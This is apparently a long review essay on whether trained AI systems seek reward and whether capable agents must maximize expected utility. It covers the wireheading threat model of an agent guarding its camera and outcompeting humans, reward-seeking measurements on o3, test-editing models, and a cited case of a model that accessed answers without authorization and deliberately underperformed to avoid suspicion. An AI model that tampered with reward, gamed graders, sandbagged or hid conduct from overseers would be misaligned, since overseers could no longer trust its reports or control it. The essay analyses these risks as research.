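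The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. The *distal* hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that it is the number the camera records. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit the past data perfectly, and no amount of such data can distinguish them. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. Because the camera determines the reward, the reward goes to 1. From then on, the agent gets more reward by controlling what the camera records than by improving the world.

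Whether the experiment is worth trying depends on how much time is left. Suppose that ordinary work yields a reward of 0.6 per step, that the paper would yield 1 per step if the proximal hypothesis is true, and that trying it loses 0.01 if the hypothesis is false. With 1,000 steps left after the test, a success adds 400 reward, so the test raises expected reward if the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of more than about 1 in 40,000. With one step left, that threshold is about 1 in 41.

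Cohen and colleagues do not require the agent to be AIXI. They consider any advanced agent that plans its actions in an unknown environment and learns about its goal from data, and they make six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at coming up with hypotheses about its environment, so it will think of the proximal one.
- It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
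- It probably has no large built-in bias towards the distal hypothesis.
- The experiment that separates the hypotheses costs little on either of them.
- If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent will test the camera and then exploit it, and the last two imply that the outcome would be catastrophic. Once the paper is in place, someone might still remove it, and the agent can always lower that risk a little further by using more energy and materials to guard the camera. People need some of that energy to grow food, and under the last assumption they would lose the competition for it.

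AIXI does not automatically meet the third assumption. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, described in the previous section, can keep it from trying an action that would yield more reward, and the same construction could keep it away from the camera. To get this result, a developer would have to build in the right bias, which is difficult without a formal description of the difference between the box and the camera. The assumption is therefore reasonable for an agent with a general-purpose prior. Giving the agent a short horizon is more practical, and Cohen and colleagues list this among the approaches that may avoid the problem.

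### An agent outside its own world

AIXI can model the camera because the camera is part of its environment, but it can't model the computer it runs on in the same way. In the formal theory, AIXI's actions enter the environment from outside. AIXI also considers only computable environments, and none of these can contain an exact copy of AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable.

AIXI can assign some probability to an action being followed by a reward of 0 forever. But it has no hypothesis in which its own later choices depend on a processor that is about to break, so it always plans as if it will go on choosing. Genewein and colleagues call the ideal that AIXI represents "theoretically well understood", but that understanding is of an agent without a body. The theory is therefore a poor guide to the part of the catastrophe in which the agent defends its own hardware.

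Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, model the agent as part of the world. The agent's hypotheses are whole *universes*, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and updates both predictions as it learns.

Being embedded changes what an agent infers from its own behaviour. Suppose two identical copies of an AI system play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other's will defect. An embedded agent can treat its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice, and so decide to cooperate.

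Such an agent's predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses, a condition called a *grain of truth*. The condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, which contains the hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that use the device, so their ideal agent is no more buildable than AIXI. It also still maximizes reward, so placing it in the world does not remove the ambiguity between the box and the camera.

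Like this embedded agent, language models predict both incoming text and their own output. But Meulemans and colleagues point to a large difference. Developers usually start with the predictive model and then apply *model-free reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behavior earned reward in the past. Unlike AIXI, this training procedure does not use the model's predictions to plan for future reward.

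### Reward as a cause of change in the network

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, built an objection on this difference in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022). In a simple version of the training method he had in mind, a network takes an action a after a history h and receives a reward r. The algorithm then changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · r · ∇ log π(a | h)

Here π(a | h) is the probability the network gave to the action, ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely, and α is a small constant. A larger reward r moves the parameters further in that direction, but the network doesn't need to receive r as an input or represent it in any way.

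Turner concluded that reward shapes a network but does not necessarily become its aim. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats one of his examples, a robot with a learned rule to grab trash whenever its trash detector fires near the center of its visual field. Reward strengthened this rule, but the rule is about trash. Turner also asked why such a robot would press a button that gives it reward. If it never pressed the button in training, no update has made pressing more likely. If it understands its own training, it has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would teach the robot to care about the button and therefore collect less trash.

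Real networks have learned aims of this sort. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin that, during training, always lay at the right-hand end of a level. The agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there, so it was aiming at neither the coin nor the reward.

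Turner is right that training a network with reward doesn't imply that the network aims at reward, so the fact that AIXI maximizes reward doesn't by itself show that trained models seek it. This doesn't settle how often training produces a network that does aim at reward.

### Why training might still favour reward-seeking

Several replies accept Turner's account of training and ask which learned patterns it will strengthen most. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts this from two things: how far a pattern leads to behaviour that causes training to select it, and how likely the pattern was to begin with. Grabbing trash earns reward only where there is trash. Working out what the grader will score highly, and doing that, earns reward almost everywhere. (A *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's outputs.)

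So the variety of training should matter. If 10,000 updates are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one environment can benefit from at most 1,000 of them, while a strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all 10,000. With 1,000 environments, the trick can benefit from at most 10 updates, and the general strategy can still benefit from all 10,000. *Physics of RL* shows in a mathematical toy model that reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it was very improbable at the start, as long as the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor.

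Unlike Turner's robot, language models have also read about graders and unit tests in their training text, so they don't have to trigger a reward by accident to learn that it exists. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

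These replies make reward-seeking plausible, but they don't show that it is more likely than similar motivations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also expect related motivations that training would favour for similar reasons. For instance, a model that wants developers to deploy it may behave in training just like one that wants reward, as may a model that wants what its developers want, provided the grader rewards the right things. Models that behave the same way in training earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour one motivation over another, and researchers can't identify a model's motivation by observing it in training.

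### Measuring whether models follow the grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research separated these possibilities by changing a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which the model's behaviour depends causally on those beliefs. A model that seeks reward should act differently once it believes that the grader rewards something else.

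The researchers gave the model the new belief by training it a little further on made-up articles, memos and transcripts in which the belief was true. Stating the belief in the prompt would not work well, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognize a test. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports using about 4,600 documents for each version of the facts. The documents described only what someone preferred, never how an AI system responded, so that the model had no such response to copy.

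Even so, early results were ambiguous. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain coding style sometimes inferred that everyone else liked it too. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learned that the grader G prefers a feature f and the other authority D prefers its opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is how often each copy's output shows the feature:

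grader gap = rate of f when G wants f and D does not − rate of f when D wants f and G does not

A positive gap means the grader had more influence than its rival. The first features were stylistic choices in Python code, such as single or double quotation marks.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority each time on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model, which had already favoured the grader before training. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the size of a single gap harder to interpret than a change in the gap from one model to another.

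They then applied the method to four snapshots from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from the early to the late snapshots, while the gaps between other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on the short Python tasks and on one set of agent tasks, but results were mixed on two other sets.

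The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. In one condition the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and in the other they described the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
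|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke its promise about as often in the 87 percent condition as it had before reading any documents, so most of the effect came from the other condition. There, believing that the grader rewarded honesty made the model far more honest, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. An honest answer from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it would stay honest under a different grader.

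Højmark and colleagues also tested models whose training by Redwood Research had led them to cheat on coding tasks by editing the unit tests. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes cheating from reward-seeking. A well-known game-playing agent cheated by steering a boat in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may decide not to cheat only because it expects a grader to catch it. Still, one would expect models that cheat in sophisticated ways to pay more attention to graders, and they did. On one coding feature, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for that of Kimi K2.5.

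The evidence that reward-seeking increases during ordinary reinforcement learning comes from a single run of a single model family. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because the documents may not have instilled the belief. But Olmo's training may also have been too different from o3's, or too limited, to produce reward-seeking. A theory of which kinds of training produce it would help decide between these explanations.

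### Towards a theory of which traits spread

The beginnings of such a theory borrow from evolutionary biology. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each output by 1 + η(r − r̄), where r is the output's reward, r̄ is the average reward and η is a small constant. If s is 1 for outputs that show some trait and 0 for the rest, the share of outputs with the trait changes by

Δ(share) = η · Cov(s, r)

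The covariance Cov(s, r) is positive when outputs with the trait earn more than average. This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If a tenth of outputs show the trait and earn 0.2 more than the others on average, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. The trait spreads even if it doesn't cause the additional reward and only tends to occur in outputs that earn more.

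*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on small language models. Reward depended on the quality of an action, and the experimenters varied how common a trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, traits that correlated negatively became rarer, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait that appeared in no output could not spread, however much reward it would have earned.

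Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team checked it against several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This prediction supports the reasoning in *Physics of RL*.

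The prediction compares training runs of equal compute, so it doesn't imply that every larger run will produce more reward-seeking. It also assumes that reward-seeking is rewarded in most of the environments. Its advantage shrinks if developers catch and penalize models that cater to the grader against the users' wishes. Variety in the environments also helps other general strategies, such as carefully doing what the user asked. Which strategy training favors depends on how common each was at the start and how often the grader rewards something the user did not want.

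### From pleasing a grader to seizing the reward channel

In the story of the box and the camera, the box is always right, so an agent that improves the number on the box also does what its makers want. Højmark and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the grader's verdict conflicts with the makers' wishes, and found that late versions of o3 tend to do what the grader favours. This partly answers Turner, because it shows that reinforcement learning can produce a network whose behaviour depends on its beliefs about reward. But a model that uses single quotation marks to satisfy a grader is still earning approval in the normal way. It isn't tampering with the reward signal, as an agent would be if it put something in front of the camera.

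Redwood's models edited the tests that determined their reward, which is interference with the reward channel on a small scale. Højmark and colleagues report that snapshots of o3 opened grading scripts or searched for them in up to a third of the samples on some tests. They also cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". So when the means are easily available, some trained models do what the first half of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument predicts. But they may do this without weighing two hypotheses about reward. In Redwood's case, reinforcement learning directly strengthened the test editing, which happened often and earned high reward.

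This kind of selection can't directly produce a takeover of the reward channel if none happened in training, because a trait that no output shows doesn't covary with reward. The takeover would have to come from a broader trait, such as a general aim of getting reward by any available means, combined with the ability to plan something new. The results on gpt-oss-120b are some evidence that traits broaden in this way. The documents never mentioned editing tests, yet the model that had learned to edit tests also became much more responsive to a grader's taste in code.

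The second half of the argument also requires a long horizon. According to Redwood Research, the classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, which may be a single coding task. Such a model would gain nothing from guarding a camera for decades. The measurements of o3 used mostly short tasks, so they can't show how far ahead a model's concern for reward extends. They also don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. These two models would behave differently once no grader had power over them.

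A short horizon may not last, either. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how one copy of a model might adopt an ambitious long-term goal while in use, perhaps because someone gave it an ambitious task, or because seeking reward makes little sense where nobody is giving any. It could then pass the goal to other copies through shared memory. The danger would then come from a goal other than reward, so Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about the camera would no longer be relevant.

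## The argument that capable agents must maximize expected utility

The argument about the reward channel applies to a trained model only if the model comes to want reward. An older argument makes no assumption about what a machine wants. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, because an agent that didn't would keep giving up things it values and getting nothing in return. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument further in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

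"As if" matters here. The claim concerns what the agent chooses, and it would hold even if nothing inside the agent calculated a utility.

### The axioms and the representation theorem

The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a walker assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 6 to carrying an umbrella and 0 to getting wet. If the chance of rain is 30 percent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 7 and taking it has 6. At a 50 percent chance of rain, the expected utility of leaving it falls to 5, so an expected-utility maximizer takes it.

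The theory derives these numbers from preferences. A *prospect* is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A ≻ B means that the agent strictly prefers prospect A to prospect B, and A ≽ B means that it finds A at least as good. An agent is indifferent if both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out four axioms:

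- *Completeness*: for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can compare any two prospects.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Continuity*: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. The agent will risk C for a good enough chance of A, and will refuse if the risk is too high.
- *Independence*: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Adding the same chance of something else to both sides does not reverse a preference.

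In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences obey these axioms if and only if some utility function represents those preferences, meaning that A ≽ B exactly when A's expected utility is at least B's. Theorems of this kind are called representation theorems.

The proof constructs the utility function. If an athlete considers gold the best outcome and no medal the worst, these get utilities of 1 and 0. By continuity, some gamble between gold and no medal is exactly as good to the athlete as silver for sure. If that gamble has a 70 percent chance of gold, silver gets a utility of 0.7. By independence, the gamble can then replace silver wherever silver occurs. A 50 percent chance of silver and otherwise no medal becomes a 35 percent chance of gold, so the athlete must prefer a 40 percent chance of gold. The same replacement turns every prospect into some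 chance of gold, and that chance is the prospect's expected utility.

The theorem applies to an AI system only if the system's preferences obey the axioms. Capability, waste and loss do not appear in the theorem, so anyone making the argument has to give a separate reason to think that a capable system's preferences will obey the axioms.

### Money pumps

The usual reason is that an agent who violates an axiom can lose something for nothing. In Yudkowsky's example, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They are about to get a slice of mushroom and pay a penny to have pineapple instead. They then swap the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free, and end up with the slice they started with and one penny less. This is a *money pump*, and the person has followed a dominated strategy, because keeping the first slice would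 have left them better off by their own preferences.

A similar trick works against violations of independence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers an even gamble between B and C to an even gamble between A and C. It starts with the gamble between A and C and pays a penny to replace A with B. If the coin then falls so that it gets B, it pays another penny to change B into A. However the coin falls, it ends up with what the original gamble would have given it, minus a penny or two. (An agent that looked ahead could refuse the first swap, so careful versions of these arguments also have to deal with foresight.)

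Yudkowsky also shows how someone's choices can imply consistent numbers that the person never thinks about. Robert, a hospital administrator, has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could have saved more lives with less money. If no reallocation of the money could improve on his choices, he behaves as if he had a single price for a life, leaving aside options too big for the remaining budget. The example doesn't show that he ought to save lives, since it assumes that he wants to.

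Bales reconstructs the argument about AI with three premises:

1. For each axiom, someone could offer an agent that violates it a series of trades leading to a guaranteed loss.
2. Advanced AI will not be open to such trades.
3. Knowing that an AI system acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

The first two premises and the representation theorem together imply that advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility. If the third premise is also true, this conclusion is worth knowing. Bales rejects all three premises, but a weaker version of each may be true.

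### An agent that cannot rank two options

An agent that has to choose between two options can still violate completeness, because it can lack a preference without being indifferent. Imagine someone who has no preference between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo. If they are indifferent, a raise of €100 a year in Lisbon will make them prefer that job. If they still cannot rank the jobs after the raise, they have a *preferential gap*, and their preferences are incomplete. No utility function can represent this gap, because it would have to give Oslo the same number as Lisbon with the raise and Lisbon without it, although the person prefers Lisbon with the raise to Lisbon without it.

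Let A be the Lisbon job, A− the same job with €100 less, and B the Oslo job. An agent with a gap between B and each of the others starts with A. Someone offers it B in exchange, and it may accept because it does not prefer A to B. Then someone offers it A− in exchange for B, and it may accept again. It now has A−, although it could have kept A.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that an agent can avoid this loss by never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A when it traded A for B. Since A− is strictly worse than A, it now refuses A− and keeps B. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B.

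The rule never forces an agent to act against a strict preference in any series of offers, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between X and Y. The rule forbids X because A ≻ X, but the agent strictly prefers X to Y. Then A ≻ X ≻ Y, so A is strictly better than both. An agent that knew X and Y were coming would have kept A, and so would not face this choice.

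The rule also leaves the gap in place. An agent that starts with B and has never turned down A may still accept A−. Its choice between B and A− depends on what it turned down earlier, so assigning each of the three jobs a fixed number can't reproduce its behavior. One critic objected that the rule gradually completes the preferences, since each choice limits later ones. Thornley agreed but replied that the preferences become complete only after the agent has faced a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

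### Contracts that fill the gaps

Thornley hoped to use preferential gaps. An agent that cannot rank an early shutdown against a late one might not spend resources to change when its shutdown happens. John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* that a capable agent would have a reason to remove these gaps, though Wentworth had argued the opposite four years earlier.

Their example treats an agent with incomplete preferences as a pair of people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. The table gives each person's utilities.

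| Person | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair can't reach pepperoni through anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell let them sign a contract before any offers arrive. Under it, John gives up his veto on the first move with some probability, and David gives up his on the second with another. They choose the probabilities so that the pair ends up with anchovy as often as before.

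Suppose that over 100 evenings without the contract they would have eaten mushroom 40 times, anchovy 20 times and pepperoni 40 times. If the contract moves ten evenings from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, the totals become 30, 20 and 50. David's total utility rises from 180 to 190 and John's from 220 to 230. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps of this kind can do better by its own standards if it commits to filling them. An agent that has filled them all is a utility maximizer. They note that the argument as it stands requires both people to expect the same offers. The argument also treats the pair as short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract.

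Thornley replied that the gain exists because the veto is short-sighted. An agent that foresees the offer of pepperoni can accept anchovy as a step towards it, without a contract or a change in its preferences. Wentworth objected that real agents don't know which offers will come. Thornley answered that they can treat uncertain offers as gambles. If the agent has an even chance of being offered pepperoni and would accept it, taking anchovy now amounts to an even gamble between pepperoni and anchovy, which the agent can compare with mushroom. If the agent loses out because it overlooked an offer, it doesn't know what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to revise its preferences.

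A far-sighted developer could still benefit from filling the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences, and Thornley allowed that ordinary training might fill them whether or not the developer intended it. He also conceded that an agent may be indifferent to having its gaps filled, and so do nothing to protect them. The money pump therefore gives a capable agent little reason to complete its own preferences, but this does not show that the gaps would survive training. Whether they would depends on which choices the training rewards, and experiments can test this.

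### Whether the theorem exists

Advocates of the argument often appeal to "coherence theorems", a large family that Yudkowsky describes with the phrase "All roads lead to Rome". Thornley reviewed the cited theorems and concluded that none establishes the claim the argument needs, which is that any agent not representable as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to follow a dominated strategy. The representation theorems don't mention dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

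Critics called this a dispute about wording, because every theorem has assumptions and English summaries usually leave some out. The complete class theorem gives roughly the promised result if one also assumes complete and transitive preferences.

The two sides hardly disagree about the mathematics. But I think the dispute is about more than wording, because someone who hears that the result is a theorem has no reason to ask whether a machine's preferences are complete.

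A precise version of the claim is that every strategy which does not maximize expected utility is dominated by another. *Let's look for coherence theorems* gives a counterexample. A player may decline to play and get nothing, or pick any whole number. If the pick matches a hidden number, the player gets a bad outcome, and otherwise a good one. Declining is not dominated, because every pick does worse than declining in one possible case. But declining can't maximize expected utility. Suppose the bad outcome has a utility of −1,000,000, the good one 1, and getting nothing 0. Whatever probabilities the player gives to the hidden numbers, some number has a probability below one in two million, and picking that number has a positive expected utility. The same reasoning works for any other utilities.

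The example may have little bearing on real machines, because it needs infinitely many numbers and the claim holds for games that last a single turn. One commenter objected that a player who declines every bet, however good the odds, is clearly passing up money. But calling the odds good already assumes probabilities, and the theorem was supposed to show why an agent should use them.

### Continuity

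Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict how an AI system behaves, rather than to describe how it decides. Bales finds no money pump for continuity.

Consider an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would always take B over a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Let A− be A minus a penny, and suppose the agent still prefers A− to B. By transitivity, it also prefers A− to every such gamble. It will therefore pay a penny to remove any risk of C, whether 10 percent or one in a trillion. The penny buys a lower risk of C, so this isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may look foolish. An AI system designed to prevent suffering might behave this way if it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

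This refutes the first premise as stated, but it gives little reason to worry less about AI. Mathematicians have models of agents that violate continuity, for example by giving one goal absolute priority over another. Such an agent could pursue its first goal as relentlessly as any expected-utility maximizer. Bales also suggests keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, which seems reasonable as long as nobody presents it as a consequence of avoiding loss.

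### Whether capable systems avoid exploitation

The case for the second premise is that developers put great effort into making AI systems competent, and losing things for nothing is incompetent. Bales accepts that this effort makes systems less exploitable, but doubts that it eliminates exploitable behavior entirely.

Company boards face strong competition, and many decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority then prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. The board has circular preferences even though none of its members do. Boards survive anyway, presumably because rivals rarely have the chance to use a money pump against them or because the advantages of voting outweigh the risk.

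An exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences and control the goods in question. Someone who knows that much can often use easier methods, such as fraud, and obeying the axioms does not protect an agent from false information. Consistency also takes computation. A world described by only 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion possible states, so an agent can't consider them all before each decision. And an AI system with circular preferences might not want a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with consistent preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. The successor might then pay to exchange C for A, which is a worse outcome by the first system's preferences.

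Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He answers that people would not notice the remaining mistakes of a much more intelligent machine, so they might as well think of it as coherent. That is a plausible reason not to expect to outwit such a machine at trading, but it is weaker than the original claim, because a system can still be inconsistent in ways that people cannot detect.

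Bales replaces the premise with the claim that AI systems will come closer to maximizing expected utility than they otherwise would, especially in situations that are common or where exploitation is a serious risk. For trained models, the common situations are likely to resemble those in training. Like the near-optimality condition discussed earlier, this claim allows large departures from maximization in rare situations.

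### Why every agent maximizes something

Suppose all these difficulties had solutions and an advanced AI system did act as if it maximized expected utility. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that we still couldn't infer anything about its behavior from this.

Take any policy that specifies one action a after each history h. Define a utility function that gives 1 for each step where the agent does what the policy specifies, and 0 for every other step:

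U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives an agent 1 at each step where it follows the policy and 0 at each step where it doesn't. No agent can do better than one that always follows the policy, so the policy maximizes expected utility for that function. This holds for the policy of a chess champion or of a robot that lies on the floor and twitches.

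The same move defends agents that seem to be money-pumped. In Bales's example, an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences seem circular, but it may have wanted a banana first, then a carrot, then an apple, and got each for a penny. People do this all the time. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a traveler who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home.

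Whether the axioms rule out any behavior therefore depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are things such as fruits or jobs, the axioms rule out some behavior, but an agent may reasonably violate them because it cares about when or how it gets those things. If outcomes are whole histories of the world, the axioms rule out no observable behavior. Even Thornley's agent, whose choice between B and A− depends on what it has turned down, maximizes a utility function over histories.

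Shah added a thought experiment. If advanced AI is dangerous, it should also be dangerous in a world without chance, where it could foresee the result of every action. In such a world, continuity and independence don't constrain the agent, because they concern gambles. The only remaining requirement is that the agent can rank outcomes consistently. It would be very surprising if that alone implied a catastrophe, so the danger must come from which outcomes the agent ranks highest.

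*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but distinguishes the twitching robot from the chess champion. A utility function for the robot has to list its twitches, so it is longer than a mechanical description and predicts no better. For the champion, "it tries to win" is short and predicts a great deal. This suggests that a useful definition would depend on how well a simple utility function predicts behavior, which is a stronger condition than the axioms impose.

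### Pressure from inside the agent

Grace replied that Shah had shown only that coherence makes no behavior impossible, and that it could still make some behavior much more likely. An observer can always invent preferences that fit what an agent did, but the agent may have other preferences, and those may conflict. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they agree.

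In another of Grace's examples, an assistant program signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for a membership with classes they can't attend. If the program's goal was exactly this sequence of purchases, it has no reason to change. If its goal is for the user to have both money and a good membership, but it weighs them differently from one decision to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. The program might correct this itself, its makers might correct it, or a more consistent competitor might replace it.

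Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent's concerns much the same, but with less conflict between them. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start caring strongly about one particular sequence of trades. It will also pursue its aims more effectively because it will stop undoing its own work.

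*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary written mainly by Grace for the research group AI Impacts, lists the conditions under which this pressure would change an agent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, and the likely loss must be big enough to deserve attention. The agent must also respond to the loss by becoming more consistent, instead of concluding that losing money is fine because each trade was good. The pressure may be so weak that it often makes no difference, as humans still violate the axioms after hundreds of thousands of years.

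This reply restores some content to the argument, but only for agents that already have preferences about things like money or memberships. The pressure does not apply to a system that merely tends to behave in certain ways, although its makers' preferences may put similar pressure on it.

### Which outcomes the utility function must cover

The argument from expected utility to danger needs an additional premise about what the agent's utility function covers. Compare three utility functions:

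- One point for each twitch in a fixed sequence.
- One point for finishing a particular spreadsheet by five o'clock today, and nothing for anything else.
- One point for every chess game won, anywhere and at any time.

An agent with any of these can obey all four axioms. The first agent has no use for money or computers. The second might want a little more computing power this afternoon, but gains nothing from what happens tomorrow. The third could always use more machines to play on, and would lose points if someone switched it off. Bales calls utility functions like the third *broadly scoped*, meaning they cover long periods and large areas and are hard to satisfy. Separate theorems address whether most goals of this kind favor gaining power. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) doubts that the idea behind those theorems is clear enough to predict anything.

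Advocates can support the additional premise with facts about training. Developers often reward models for results, such as code that passes its tests, and a model that went in circles would score badly. Companies also want systems that can carry out long projects. These are good reasons to expect some concern with results. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) lists as a key point that superintelligent AI is very likely to show goal-oriented behavior, and these reasons can support that view without any coherence theorem. But rewarding results doesn't determine how far ahead a model's concern extends, or whether the model cares about the result, the grader's approval or something else that training happened to strengthen. A model's utility function also predicts little about its actions without some knowledge of the model's beliefs, since odd enough probabilities can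 make almost any action look sensible.

The argument still supports a modest prediction. If a system has fairly stable preferences about things in the world, it should become more consistent over time in situations where inconsistency causes losses and somebody can detect it. Researchers have begun to test whether language models have such preferences. Suppose a company's AI agent pays $50 to save an hour on one computing job but refuses to pay $10 to save an hour on another that is just as urgent. The company is wasting money, and if it notices, it will probably retrain or replace the agent. The next version should trade money for time at a steadier rate, but the company couldn't tell from that rate whether the agent would let itself be switched off.

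## Whether language models have the preferences the theorems describe

The company in the last example could work out how its agent trades money for time by recording many of the agent's choices. Researchers study language models in much the same way. They repeatedly have a model choose between two outcomes, look for utilities that would account for the choices, and check whether the choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.

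### From forced choices to a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two outcomes to a model and told it to choose one by replying with only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the outcomes. They used the share of answers favoring an outcome to estimate how reliably the model prefers it to the other.

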